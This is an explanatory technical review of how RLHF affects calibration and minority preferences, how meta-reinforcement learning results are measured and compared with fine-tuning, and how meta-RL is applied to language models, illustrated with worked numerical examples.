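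RLHF can make a model overconfident even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, matching their true chances of being right. A reward model that scores each answer by that chance gives 0.7 and 0.3. With β at 0.2, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4. It then chooses A about 95% of the time, although A is right in only 70% of such cases.

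The model is right more often, but it is now overconfident. In this example, its probabilities still rank the answers correctly, so a developer could restore much of the calibration by rescaling them against questions with known answers. Rescaling wouldn't fix errors in the reward itself, which can make the model most confident where people were most easily persuaded.

There is less evidence of progress on calibration than on academic benchmarks. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues report measures calibration, so their higher scores don't show whether it improved or worsened. Anyone who plans to use a model's probabilities, for example to decide which answers a person should check, needs to test calibration separately after every stage of training.

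### Whose preferences the model learns

The same sharpening of probabilities affects people who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a short answer, 30% always prefer a detailed one, and the SFT model produces each equally often. A Bradley-Terry reward model correctly learns this split and scores the short answer about 0.85 points higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives short answers 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer them. With β at 0.1, it gives them more than 99.9% of the time.

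If a tie counts as half a win, the second policy beats the SFT model in 60% of comparisons. Its win rate is 75% among people who like short answers and 25% among the others. The overall figure doesn't show that nearly a third of these people got a worse model. Raters' agreement and the reward model's accuracy wouldn't show this either, unless the researchers calculated them for each group.

Hiring more raters makes the 70% estimate more precise but doesn't change the outcome. Using a larger reward model that gives each answer one score, as in Nemotron-Cascade, doesn't change it either, and neither does switching to DPO, which has the same objective as RLHF. To serve both groups, the model needs information about which group the user belongs to, or the developer has to decide how much weight to give the smaller group.

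Tests that use AI judges can also favor the majority's view. Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the ranking that most people would give. That is a sensible way to predict an average win rate, but it makes GPT-4 unsuitable for finding out whether a minority likes the model less.

The data used to train reward models may represent more kinds of people than it did in 2022. For example, one of the public datasets used to train Nemotron-Cascade's reward model includes comparisons in several languages. But a wider mix of raters helps only if the developer wants the model to reflect their average preferences. Shared biases can also survive training. *RLHF Deciphered* cites earlier work in which RLHF models expressed more positive sentiment towards every group tested but showed biases similar to those of the original models.

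## How a meta-reinforcement learning gain is measured

Meta-RL avoids most of the problems with raters and judges, because a simulator can measure, for example, whether a robot ran in the right direction. But an agent's score changes while it learns a test task, so researchers have to decide when to measure it. They also have to choose the test tasks and decide how to count the long training before the test.

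### Adaptation curves and their summaries

Researchers split the tasks into a training set and a test set. They then fix how much experience the agent may gather on each test task and plot its average return against that experience, which gives an adaptation curve. A high starting point means that the agent does well before it has any experience of the task, and a steep rise means that it learns the task quickly.

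Many papers also include a similar-looking plot with the amount of meta-training on the horizontal axis and the return on test tasks after a fixed amount of adaptation on the vertical axis. A method that needs a hundredth as much meta-training data as another to reach a given return doesn't necessarily learn a new task any faster.

To rank two agents, researchers must reduce each agent's adaptation curve to a single number, and the choice of number can decide which agent ranks higher. For example, two imaginary agents might each get three episodes on a test task.

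| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Agent B | 50 | 55 | 58 | 163 |

Agent A scores higher on the last episode, while Agent B scores higher on the first and on the total, 163 to 160. Beck and colleagues use an objective that leaves out the first K episodes, so K = 0 gives the total and K = 2 gives the last episode. With K = 1, A leads by 140 to 113. Some readers look instead at the improvement from first to last episode, which is 60 points for A and 8 for B, but an agent can do well on that measure just by starting badly. The total is the right measure when early mistakes cause damage, and the last episode is the right one when practice is harmless.

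The best-known papers measure the gain in different ways. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) counts all the reward an agent collects over its episodes on a task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which introduced MAML, reports the return after each gradient step. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, which introduced PEARL, reports the return after two practice episodes. Ranking these methods by one measure can be unfair to an agent trained to do well on another.

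DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, scores its agent, AdA, only on the last attempt and tells it in advance how many attempts it has. AdA can therefore use the early attempts to explore without lowering its score. Each point on its curve comes from a separate test with a different number of attempts, so the curve doesn't show how AdA performs on the earlier attempts within a test.

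### The usual benchmarks

Much early work used simulated runners. Finn and colleagues trained a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" to run forwards or backwards, or to run at a target speed between 0 and 2 for the cheetah and 0 and 3 for the ant. The agent isn't told the target speed or direction and has to work it out from its rewards. The PEARL paper has six tests of this kind, including one that changes the physical properties of a walking robot.

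Three of those six tests have 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, and the walking robot test has 40 and 10. The two tests of forward and backward running have only two tasks each, so they can't test the agent on a new direction. A high score on them shows that the agent quickly recognises which of two familiar tasks it faces. The speed tests use new targets, but a hundred training speeds spread between 0 and 2 would be only about 0.02 apart, so almost every new speed is close to one the agent has practised.

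Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. ML1, its easiest meta-RL test, uses a single type of task and changes only the positions of objects and goals. ML10 has 10 training tasks and ML45 has 45, and both test the agent on five tasks not used in training (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, *Meta-World+*, 2025). The score is the average success rate on those five. An agent gets 20% if it always solves one task and never solves the others, or if it solves each task a fifth of the time.

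DeepMind's XLand benchmark is a three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks in the version used for AdA. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when certain objects meet, some of which may be hidden. In one task, the black cube doesn't exist at first, and the agent has to create it by bringing the right objects together. A wrong combination destroys something the agent needs. The agent gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

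The Adaptive Agents Team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks sampled the same way as the training tasks, after removing any game that also appeared in training. The team also built 30 single-player tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive. Some of these are much less like the training tasks. Most training tasks require lifting objects, but in one hand-built task, hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push objects instead.

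### The headline results

**RL² (2016).** Duan and colleagues compared their recurrent agent with hand-designed algorithms for the same problems. One test used randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions. The table shows the agent's total reward beside that of the best hand-designed algorithm in each row.

| Episodes allowed | Random actions | Best hand-designed algorithm | RL² |
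|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² is ahead up to 50 episodes and behind from 75. Duan and colleagues suggest that it does well with few episodes because it learned to stop exploring early, which works better when data is limited, and that it falls behind because the outer loop's training problem gets harder as the number of episodes grows.

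They checked the second explanation on a simpler problem, choosing repeatedly among 50 slot machines with unknown odds. Over 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9, while the Gittins index, a classical method, earned 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index. So the network could represent a better strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

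In a third test the agent searched the same small maze for a target twice. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had evidently remembered something. In further episodes, which it hadn't trained for, the average rose slightly, to between 42 and 44. These figures show that the method can work in mazes, but they come from the best of several training runs, and Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly between runs, so the figures don't show how well a typical run does.

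In the 2017 MAML paper, Finn and colleagues report that the cheetah's average return on forward and backward running rose from −51 before adaptation to 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. Each gradient step used 20 runs of 200 time steps, or 4,000 interactions. A rival method that adapted only a small set of extra inputs had a higher return before adaptation, −40, but stayed there afterward.

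The PEARL paper (2019) claims that PEARL needs 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than earlier methods, and that its final return is 50% to 100% higher in five of the six running tests. The older methods ran for 100 million time steps, so if the ratio refers to those full runs, PEARL needed about 1 to 5 million. A large saving is plausible because PEARL reuses stored experience, but the exact factor is less certain because each result averages only three seeds. The paper also notes that its own version of RL² did much better than previously reported, possibly because of a newer training algorithm and better settings. PEARL's lead would have looked even larger against those earlier scores.

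**AdA (2023).** More attempts improved AdA's last-attempt score on over 80% of the 1,000 sampled tasks. Learning to adapt did not lower its first-attempt scores, which matched those of an agent trained only on single attempts. To test the claim that AdA adapts on human timescales, the Adaptive Agents Team had 100 people play the 30 hand-made tasks after 23 practice tasks. Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply.

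Two details weaken the comparison with people. The hand-made tasks weren't in the training set, but the team used scores on them to choose the settings for its best agent, which probably makes AdA look slightly better than it is. Players also reported lag, so the team added a second chart that divides each side's scores by that side's best score. This chart compares only the shapes of the two curves, not their levels.

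"Human timescale" refers to how quickly AdA adapts after training. The training itself took 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of continuous play even if each step is a single frame at 30 frames per second. The human players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects, which may be why they could solve a task that AdA couldn't, one that required using one object as a tool to move another. The team says such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

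**A learned update rule (2025).** In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues meta-learn the rule an agent uses to change its parameters after gathering experience. A new agent then uses the rule to learn from scratch, so testing it takes whole training runs instead of a few episodes. The most informative runs are in environments that weren't used to find the rule, and the paper includes such tests. Success in these environments is better evidence of generality than success at a new running speed. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

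To show a gain from meta-reinforcement learning, a learned rule has to beat good hand-designed rules that had a similar amount of tuning. It should also be compared with rules learned by other methods. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a "severe lack of comparison" between these methods. Until there are more such comparisons, a good result for one learned rule is evidence for the general idea of learning rules, but not for the particular method that found it.

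### When the benchmark changes

Even results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World's developers had replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one runs from 0 to 10 in every task. Papers still report the success rate, but agents train on the reward, and all the multi-task methods that McLean and colleagues tested learned better from the new one.

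One study reran three methods for ordinary multi-task learning, in which an agent is trained and tested on the same ten tasks. The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published success rate | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

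MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's. When both are rerun with the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points with the old rewards and by about 2 with the new ones. Soft Modularization's published score almost exactly matches its rerun with the old rewards, while MOORE's is much closer to its rerun with the new rewards. The 17-point gain therefore seems to come from the change in rewards. The reward version alone doesn't explain PaCo's published score, however, which is well above both of its reruns. McLean and colleagues used their own implementations, which may differ from the originals in other ways.

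The reward change mattered less for the meta-RL methods tested. On ML10 and ML45, there was no statistical difference between MAML with the old reward, MAML with the new reward, and RL² with the new reward. That is reassuring about older MAML results, although a test with five held-out tasks could miss a moderate difference.

### Few runs and outliers

Because training runs are expensive, researchers often use very few seeds. PEARL, for example, used three. The Adaptive Agents Team used a single seed to compare AdA's components, saying it had seen little variation between seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the usual 95% margin of error for their mean is about ±25 points with three seeds and ±7 with ten.

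The mean is also sensitive to a single unusual run. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose that two methods each have eight runs:

- Method C scores 30, 32, 33, 35, 36, 38, 40 and 100.
- Method D scores 36, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 45.

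C has the higher mean, 43.0 against 40.5, because one of its runs scored extraordinarily high. For the IQM, we drop the two lowest and two highest scores of each method. That leaves 33, 35, 36 and 38 for C, which average 35.5, and 39, 40, 41 and 42 for D, which average 40.5. D has the higher IQM, which fits the impression that a typical run of D is better.

Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with bootstrap intervals. A program draws eight scores at random from C's eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their IQM. One draw might be 32, 32, 33, 36, 38, 40, 100 and 100, with an IQM of 36.75. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When there are several tasks, it redraws the runs separately for each task.

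In this example, the score of 100 appears three or more times in about 7% of draws, and at least one copy then remains after trimming. C's interval therefore extends above 50 and contains all of D's. Eight runs are too few to tell whether the 100 was a fluke or a score C achieves regularly.

McLean and colleagues followed these recommendations by running ten seeds per method and reporting IQMs with 95% intervals. After each agent had ten practice episodes, they tested it on three episodes for every goal position in every test task. Like repeated attempts at a fixed set of AIME problems, these repeated episodes make the score on the five test tasks more precise but can't show how the agent would do on a sixth.

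The IQM can also hide failures. If researchers pool scores across tasks, an agent can score zero on a fifth of the tasks and none of those zeros will enter the average. The Adaptive Agents Team often reports the 20th percentile across tasks instead. A value of 0.5 means that the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. The IQM is useful for finding out which algorithm usually trains better, but the low percentiles also matter to someone about to deploy a robot.

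### Counting the cost of meta-training

An adaptation curve starts at zero experience, but by then the agent has already trained on many other tasks. Whether that investment pays off depends on how many new tasks follow. If every cost is in the same unit and refers to reaching the same performance,

break-even number of tasks = M / (s − a)

where M is the cost of meta-training, s is the cost of learning one task from scratch and a is the cost of adapting the meta-trained agent to it.

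MAML's settings allow a rough estimate of how many new tasks are needed before meta-training saves steps overall. Finn and colleagues trained for up to 500 outer-loop updates with 40 tasks in each. If the cheetah made 20 runs of 200 environment steps before each inner gradient step and 20 after it, meta-training took up to 160 million environment steps. Adapting to a new task with one gradient step takes another 4,000. If learning a task from scratch takes a million, meta-training for the full 160 million uses fewer steps in total from the 161st new task. If it takes 10 million, the totals are equal at about 16 tasks.

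Forward and backward running has only two tasks. Training a separate policy for each, at a million steps per policy, would take an eightieth of the 160 million steps MAML uses for meta-training. The benchmark can therefore show that MAML adapts quickly, but not that it reduces total training. This makes PEARL's claim to need 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training steps than MAML more important. If the claim holds, meta-training would take fewer steps than training separate policies once there are between two and nine tasks, depending on the size of the reduction.

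M should include everything needed to produce the final agent. AdA first learned partly by imitating a smaller teacher, which had trained for 25 billion steps, so the two together needed 125 billion steps. Training both took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors. The Adaptive Agents Team also tried 18 combinations of settings for the part of the system that selects training tasks. Papers rarely include such trials in their totals, although anyone who applies the method to a new kind of task may have to repeat them.

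The size of the gain also depends on the unit used to measure it. PEARL saves experience by training repeatedly on stored data, so a hundredfold saving in steps doesn't imply a hundredfold saving in computing. On a real robot, though, steps may be the main expense. Suppose one real step costs as much as 1,000 simulated ones. MAML's 160 million simulated steps then cost the same as 160,000 real ones, and meta-training recovers its cost on the first task that would otherwise take a million real steps, provided what the agent learned in simulation works on the robot.

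The formula does not work if the adapted agent never reaches the required performance. In the random decision problems, RL² did better than the hand-designed algorithm with few episodes but worse with many, so a user with plenty of time on each task would do better with the hand-designed algorithm no matter how many tasks there were. The formula also uses the easy baseline of learning from scratch, and the break-even point would be different if the baseline were an agent pretrained on the same tasks.

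## Meta-reinforcement learning against pretraining and fine-tuning

A strong baseline for meta-RL is to train an agent on all the training tasks at once with ordinary reinforcement learning, then continue training it on the new task. The first step is multi-task learning, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes as training one model on several similar tasks to find features that help with all of them. The second is fine-tuning. Neither step needs an inner loop during training or a network that infers the task. If this method does as well as meta-RL, critics can fairly say that meta-RL adds complexity without a gain.

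### Fine-tuning on three benchmarks

The main evidence for this objection comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022). Abbeel had helped develop both MAML and RL², so the criticism came from inside the field.

Mandi and colleagues argue that most tests of meta-RL only require an agent to adapt to a variation of a task it has practised, such as running with different friction or in the opposite direction. They say that adapting to a different task is harder, as when a robot arm that has practised picking up cups and pulling a USB stick out of a computer has to push a button. In their view, success on variations gives an incomplete picture of meta-RL's weaknesses. They therefore compared multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning with three meta-RL methods on tasks they considered truly different. All the agents worked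 from images.

| | Coinrun | RLBench | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of one game | 10 robot-arm tasks, with five demonstrations each | Up to 10 games |
| Test tasks | 20 new levels | One held-out task at a time, five in all | 5 new games |
| Meta-RL methods | Reptile, RL² | Reptile, PEARL | Reptile, PEARL |
| Result | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, RL² didn't improve | Fine-tuning and Reptile did about equally well, PEARL didn't improve | PEARL didn't improve, and training from scratch was competitive |

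In Coinrun, part of a collection of games called Procgen, the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Each agent trained for 100 million steps and then had 2 million more on each new level. The fine-tuned agent learned fastest and finished highest, whatever the number of training levels. With 100 training levels, RL², which adapts only through its memory, had barely learned the game. Its average training reward was 4.7, compared with 9.7 for the multi-task agent. But with 10,000 levels, RL² scored 7.8 in training and the multi-task agent scored 7.5, so poor training doesn't explain why RL² failed to improve in that case.

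RLBench simulates a robot arm and rewards only success. Fine-tuning and Reptile did much better than PEARL or training from scratch when the agents had no demonstration of the new task. PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained agents and stayed there. As a check, the researchers trained agents to push buttons of ten colours and tested them on five new colours. PEARL did adapt in that test, so a broken implementation probably doesn't explain its failure on different tasks.

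The held-out RLBench tasks weren't equally new to the agents. Before any fine-tuning, the multi-task agent pushed the button in 63% of attempts, close to its 61% success rate on the ten tasks it had trained on, but it never took the lid off a saucepan. An average over such tasks combines some that need little adaptation with others that need a lot.

On Atari, agents had 100,000 steps on each of five new games. Training from scratch was competitive on all five, so neither kind of pretraining helped much. In a more informative appendix experiment, the researchers let PEARL update its parameters on three of the new games, and it did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents. PEARL's training had evidently produced as good a starting point as theirs, but PEARL failed to adapt without changing its parameters.

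The paper concludes that fine-tuning does as well as meta-RL or better, and its results support this on all three benchmarks. The evidence is stronger against PEARL and RL² than against Reptile, which adapts to a new task by ordinary fine-tuning and did about as well on RLBench. No benchmark included all three methods, because RL² and PEARL need different kinds of underlying algorithm. For Coinrun and RLBench, the paper reports five seeds in the charts but three in the appendix, and either number is small.

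### Four doors

Mandi and colleagues assume that an agent can recognise every task from a single observation. For example, one frame is enough to tell Pong from Breakout. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) defines meta-RL problems as those in which something about the task is hidden from the agent and stays fixed while it acts. If the agent can observe it, the problem is multi-task reinforcement learning. By that definition, the agents in the 2022 comparison all trained on multi-task problems, so the methods designed to infer a hidden task had none to infer.

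A small example shows what the assumption removes. Suppose a reward is behind one of four identical doors, each equally likely. The agent can open one door in each of ten episodes, and the reward stays behind the same door throughout.

With four doors and ten tries, an agent with memory can try a new door each time until it finds the reward, then keep choosing that door. It fails zero, one, two or three times with equal probability, which is 1.5 failures on average, so it averages 8.5 successes. An agent that guesses afresh each time averages 2.5. Multi-task pretraining without memory can't improve on that, however long it lasts, because the right door differs from task to task and nothing the agent can see identifies it. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) likewise attributes fast adaptation within a block of repeated tasks to an agent's memory of past interactions.

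If a lamp is added above the correct door, both kinds of agent can learn to follow it and succeed ten times out of ten, so memory is useless. An agent trained only with lamps would not have had to learn to search, so it might do badly if the lamp were missing. Mandi and colleagues explain PEARL's failure on RLBench in much the same way. The training tasks looked so different from one another that PEARL did not have to learn a useful summary of its experience.

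The amount of practice matters too. Suppose that the lamps are off and the agents have 10,000 episodes instead of ten. The agent with memory would average 9,998.5 successes. A fine-tuned agent that guesses for the first 100 episodes and then always picks the right door would average 9,925, which is less than 1% fewer, so the advantage that was decisive over ten episodes almost disappears.

RL² and PEARL got the same 2 million steps on each Coinrun level as the methods they were compared with, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But that is 500 times the 4,000 steps that MAML's simulated cheetah used before its first gradient step, and PEARL's original tests allowed only two practice episodes. A recurrent network trained on a few episodes per task may be unable to use thousands. In Duan and colleagues' mazes, RL² stopped improving after the two episodes it had trained for.

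Critics can still fairly reply that many real tasks are easy to recognise but hard to do. A robot may recognise a coffee machine but not know how to use it, because it has never used one. Searching behind doors also helps only because the new problem has the same structure as the training problems. If "learning to learn" only means identifying which familiar variation one is facing, it is useful but narrower than the name suggests. There is some evidence of wider transfer, such as AdA's results on hand-made tasks and the tests of Oh and colleagues' learned update rule in new environments, but neither is a comparison with multi-task pretraining.

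### Whether MAML learns quickly or reuses features

Another version of the objection is that meta-learning works because it produces good features, which ordinary training could also produce. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether good features explain MAML's success. They used few-shot image classification, in which a network must tell new classes apart after seeing a few labelled examples of each.

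With five new classes and one example of each, MAML classified 46.9% of the test images correctly. When researchers let only the last layer of the network adapt, accuracy was 46.3%. With five examples of each class, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. The earlier layers thus already provided almost all the features the network needed, and the inner loop mostly served to connect those features to the new labels. The researchers call this feature reuse.

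ANIL (almost no inner loop) is a simplified version of MAML in which only the last layer adapts, in both training and testing. Its training updates were 1.7 times as fast as MAML's on average. The table shows average returns on three reinforcement learning problems, over three seeds.

| | Cheetah, direction | Cheetah, speed | Navigation in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 170.4 | −139.0 | −20.3 |
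| ANIL | 363.2 | −120.9 | −20.1 |

Raghu and colleagues conclude that ANIL matches MAML, which is safer than concluding that ANIL is better. ANIL seems to double MAML's return on the direction task, but the 2019 rerun of MAML may have been weak, since Finn and colleagues had reported a return of 293 for MAML after one gradient step in their own version of this test.

Their results don't support the second half of the claim, that ordinary training gives features as good as MAML's. They trained the same network in several ways, removed its last layer, and classified new images by how similar their features were to those of the labelled examples. With one example per class, features from MAML gave 48.4% accuracy. Features from ordinary classification of all the training classes gave 39.7%, and those from multi-task training gave only 26.5%, less than the 32.9% from an untrained network.

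A conflict in the labels probably explains that last result. The same output of the network can stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in another, and the multi-task network had no separate last layer for each task, so it was learning contradictory answers. A simulated cheetah without memory has the same difficulty if it has to run forwards in one task and backwards in another and gets no signal of which task it is in. Pong and Breakout don't conflict in this way, because the picture shows which game is being played.

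Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, got a much better result from ordinary classification. They merged all the training classes into a single problem, trained a larger network on it, and froze the network. For each new task, they fitted only a simple linear classifier to the network's features. The table compares this approach with MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that uses the same network. It shows the percentage of images classified correctly on two standard collections, with one or five examples per class.

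| | miniImageNet, one | miniImageNet, five | tieredImageNet, one | tieredImageNet, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 81.6 |
| Frozen features and linear classifier | 62.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 84.4 |

The simple method matches MetaOptNet in the first column, within margins of error of about 0.6 points, and beats it in the others. Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first raised the simple method's miniImageNet scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. MAML's published miniImageNet scores are far lower, at 48.7% and 63.1%, but they come from a much smaller network, so the gap exaggerates the simple method's advantage.

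Ordinary classification therefore did worse than meta-learning in one study and at least as well in the other. The studies differ in network size, training method and how the network classified new images, so a simple baseline may do badly only because it was poorly built. Both studies also gave the learner its labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent has to find informative experience itself, as in the search for the right door, and good image features don't teach it how to do that.

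### How complicated meta-RL has to be

Even where memory is needed, it doesn't have to be elaborate. A recurrent agent like RL² can be built by adding a network with memory to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which according to Ni and colleagues takes only a few changed lines of code. Earlier papers often used such agents as baselines and reported that they did badly, but Ni and colleagues found that many of these baselines were poorly configured. Some used a single recurrent network both to choose actions and to estimate their value, which hindered learning.

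A well-tuned recurrent agent did at least as well as specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. Only six of the 21 were meta-RL problems; the others tested problems such as partly hidden observations or delayed rewards. The recurrent agent did better than VariBAD, a method that infers the task explicitly, on one running-direction task, with the cheetah, but worse on two others, with the four-legged ant and a humanoid.

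Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, considered this evidence inconclusive because Ni and colleagues had compared their agent with only one specialised meta-RL method and had given it extra tuning. In their own study, they tested every method with the same five learning rates and three seeds per rate. The plain recurrent agent was weak on the running tasks. They then made the recurrent network a hypernetwork, meaning that it generated the policy network's weights instead of passing the policy a summary of past experience.

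This agent had the highest returns overall. It did much better than the specialised methods on the two running-direction tasks, and about as well on running speed and on a walking robot whose physical properties vary. The paper's error bars are 68% intervals, roughly half as wide as the usual 95% ones, so the small differences may not be real. The large differences suggest that much of what the specialised methods add is unnecessary on these benchmarks.

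The complaint about complexity is therefore stronger against particular meta-RL algorithms than against meta-RL itself. An agent with a recurrent memory, trained on many tasks, is still doing meta-RL if it has to discover the task from experience. But simple code doesn't guarantee fast training. On one set of tasks outside meta-RL, Ni and colleagues' agent took 17.5 times as long as a specialised method to train for the same number of simulated steps.

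### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on Meta-World mostly confirms that adapting to variations of one task and adapting to different tasks are separate problems. McLean and colleagues see a gap between the variations of a single task in ML1 and the new types of task in ML10 and ML45, and propose that future benchmarks fill it. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was nearly perfect on six ML1 tests and did about as well as standard meta-RL on the 45 training tasks of ML45, but it failed on the five held-out tasks.

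*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result, with over 50% success on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45. The agent's memory is a small model that takes a gradient step each time the agent acts. Like a recurrent network, the agent adapts within an episode, but it does so by changing parameters, as in fine-tuning.

Najar and colleagues compared METTA with seven other meta-RL methods, including RL², MAML and PEARL. They didn't include multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning, which Mandi and colleagues had recommended as a standard baseline four years earlier. They also ran the older methods with default settings, and Ni and colleagues' work shows how much a baseline can improve with better settings. The result is evidence that meta-RL can adapt to new types of task, but not that it does so better than fine-tuning.

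*VLRLA* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a robot model that had already learned to turn images and instructions into actions. It first fine-tunes this model on six tasks and records how it improves. It then trains a model on those records to adapt to a new task from its own recent experience, without changing its parameters. Success rates rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points over 12 tasks, and by 7.3 points on the six that weren't in the training set. The average over all 12 was also higher than after fine-tuning with GRPO.

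This is a success for adaptation without fine-tuning, but half of the 12 tasks were familiar. The two averages imply a gain of about 17.5 points on those tasks, so they may account for much of the lead over GRPO. The method also depends on fine-tuning to produce the records it learns from. This moves the work to an earlier stage, which is worthwhile if the robot then meets many new tasks.

Reinforcement learning without meta-learning also has trouble with new objectives. *Online RL Fine-tuning for Flow-based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that such training made robot models more robust to changes in a scene's appearance or in how actions were carried out, but that the gains didn't carry over to entirely new goals. The models got no further training on the new goals, so this doesn't contradict Mandi and colleagues. The result suggests that fine-tuning does well on a different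 task because the agent practises that task, not because its earlier training generalises widely.

*Vintix II* (2026) gives a pretrained model a few expert demonstrations of an unseen task. Without fine-tuning, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's performance in four groups of control problems. This is evidence of fast imitation rather than good exploration, because a model that has been shown what to do doesn't have to search for a solution.

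### When each approach has the advantage

Meta-RL has the clearest advantage when the agent can't see how the tasks differ, the new tasks resemble the training tasks, and only a few episodes are available. For example, a delivery robot may have to learn how slippery today's floor is before it drops anything. In language models, too, Jiang and colleagues found that meta-RL still outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on harder versions of the training puzzles.

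Fine-tuning is the better choice when the task is recognisable but unfamiliar and practice is quick and safe. A fine-tuned agent can keep improving as long as it gets new experience, whereas an agent with fixed parameters is limited to what its memory has learned to do. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still fine-tunes pretrained agents to test how well they adapt to held-out environments. But on RLBench, each fine-tuning run took nine hours on four graphics processors, even in simulation, and a real robot might wear out or break something before finishing that much practice.

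Between these cases, the answer depends on how much data there is at each stage. In *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation*, SeWell, Li and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to imitate experts, so their results apply to reinforcement learning only indirectly. Meta-training a starting point and then adapting part of the network worked especially well when there was little pretraining data or the new task was close to the old ones. For less similar tasks, they recommend a version that adapts the whole network.

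A developer can combine the two approaches. A meta-trained agent can use its memory in the first few episodes and then update its parameters, as PEARL did successfully on the new Atari games. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers would need to train both kinds of agent on the same tasks, with equal tuning, and plot their scores on new tasks from the first episode to the millionth step. They would need to do this both with the task visible to the agent and with it hidden.

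## Meta-learning applied to language models

A language model has the kind of memory that a recurrent meta-RL agent needs, because it reads any record of a failed attempt in its context before acting. But models don't automatically make good use of such a record. Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reflect on its failures at the puzzle Sokoban. The model solved 12.1% of the puzzles within three attempts, compared with 12.9% when it retried without reflecting. Their training method, LaMer, uses meta-RL to teach the model to learn from failure.

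### Carrying reward back to earlier attempts

LaMer gives the agent up to three attempts at a task. Every attempt starts from the same position, and the series ends at the first success. After a failure, the agent is told that it didn't complete the task and is asked to write down what went wrong and a new plan. The agent then tries again with its past actions and this written reflection in its context.

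Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt only for its own result. LaMer also gives an attempt credit for later ones. Leaving aside a second discount for the steps within an attempt,

credit for attempt n = R(n) + γ · R(n+1) + γ² · R(n+2) + …

where R is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.6, an agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets credit of 3.6, 6 and 10 for its three attempts. Training also reinforces the reflections, according to the reward in the next attempt.

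Suppose an agent has two attempts at a puzzle, a win is worth 10 points, and the discount factor γ sets how much the second attempt counts. If the agent plays safe, it wins the first attempt 50% of the time, but it learns little from a loss and then wins the second only 10% of the time. If it explores to gather information, it wins the first attempt 40% of the time and, after a loss, the second 60% of the time. With γ at zero, the expected score is 5.0 for playing safe and 4.0 for exploring. With γ at 0.6, it is 5.3 for playing safe and 6.2 for exploring. Exploring becomes the better strategy when γ exceeds about 0.32. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a γ of 0.6 worked well on Sokoban and Webshop, a simulated online shop, while 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper.

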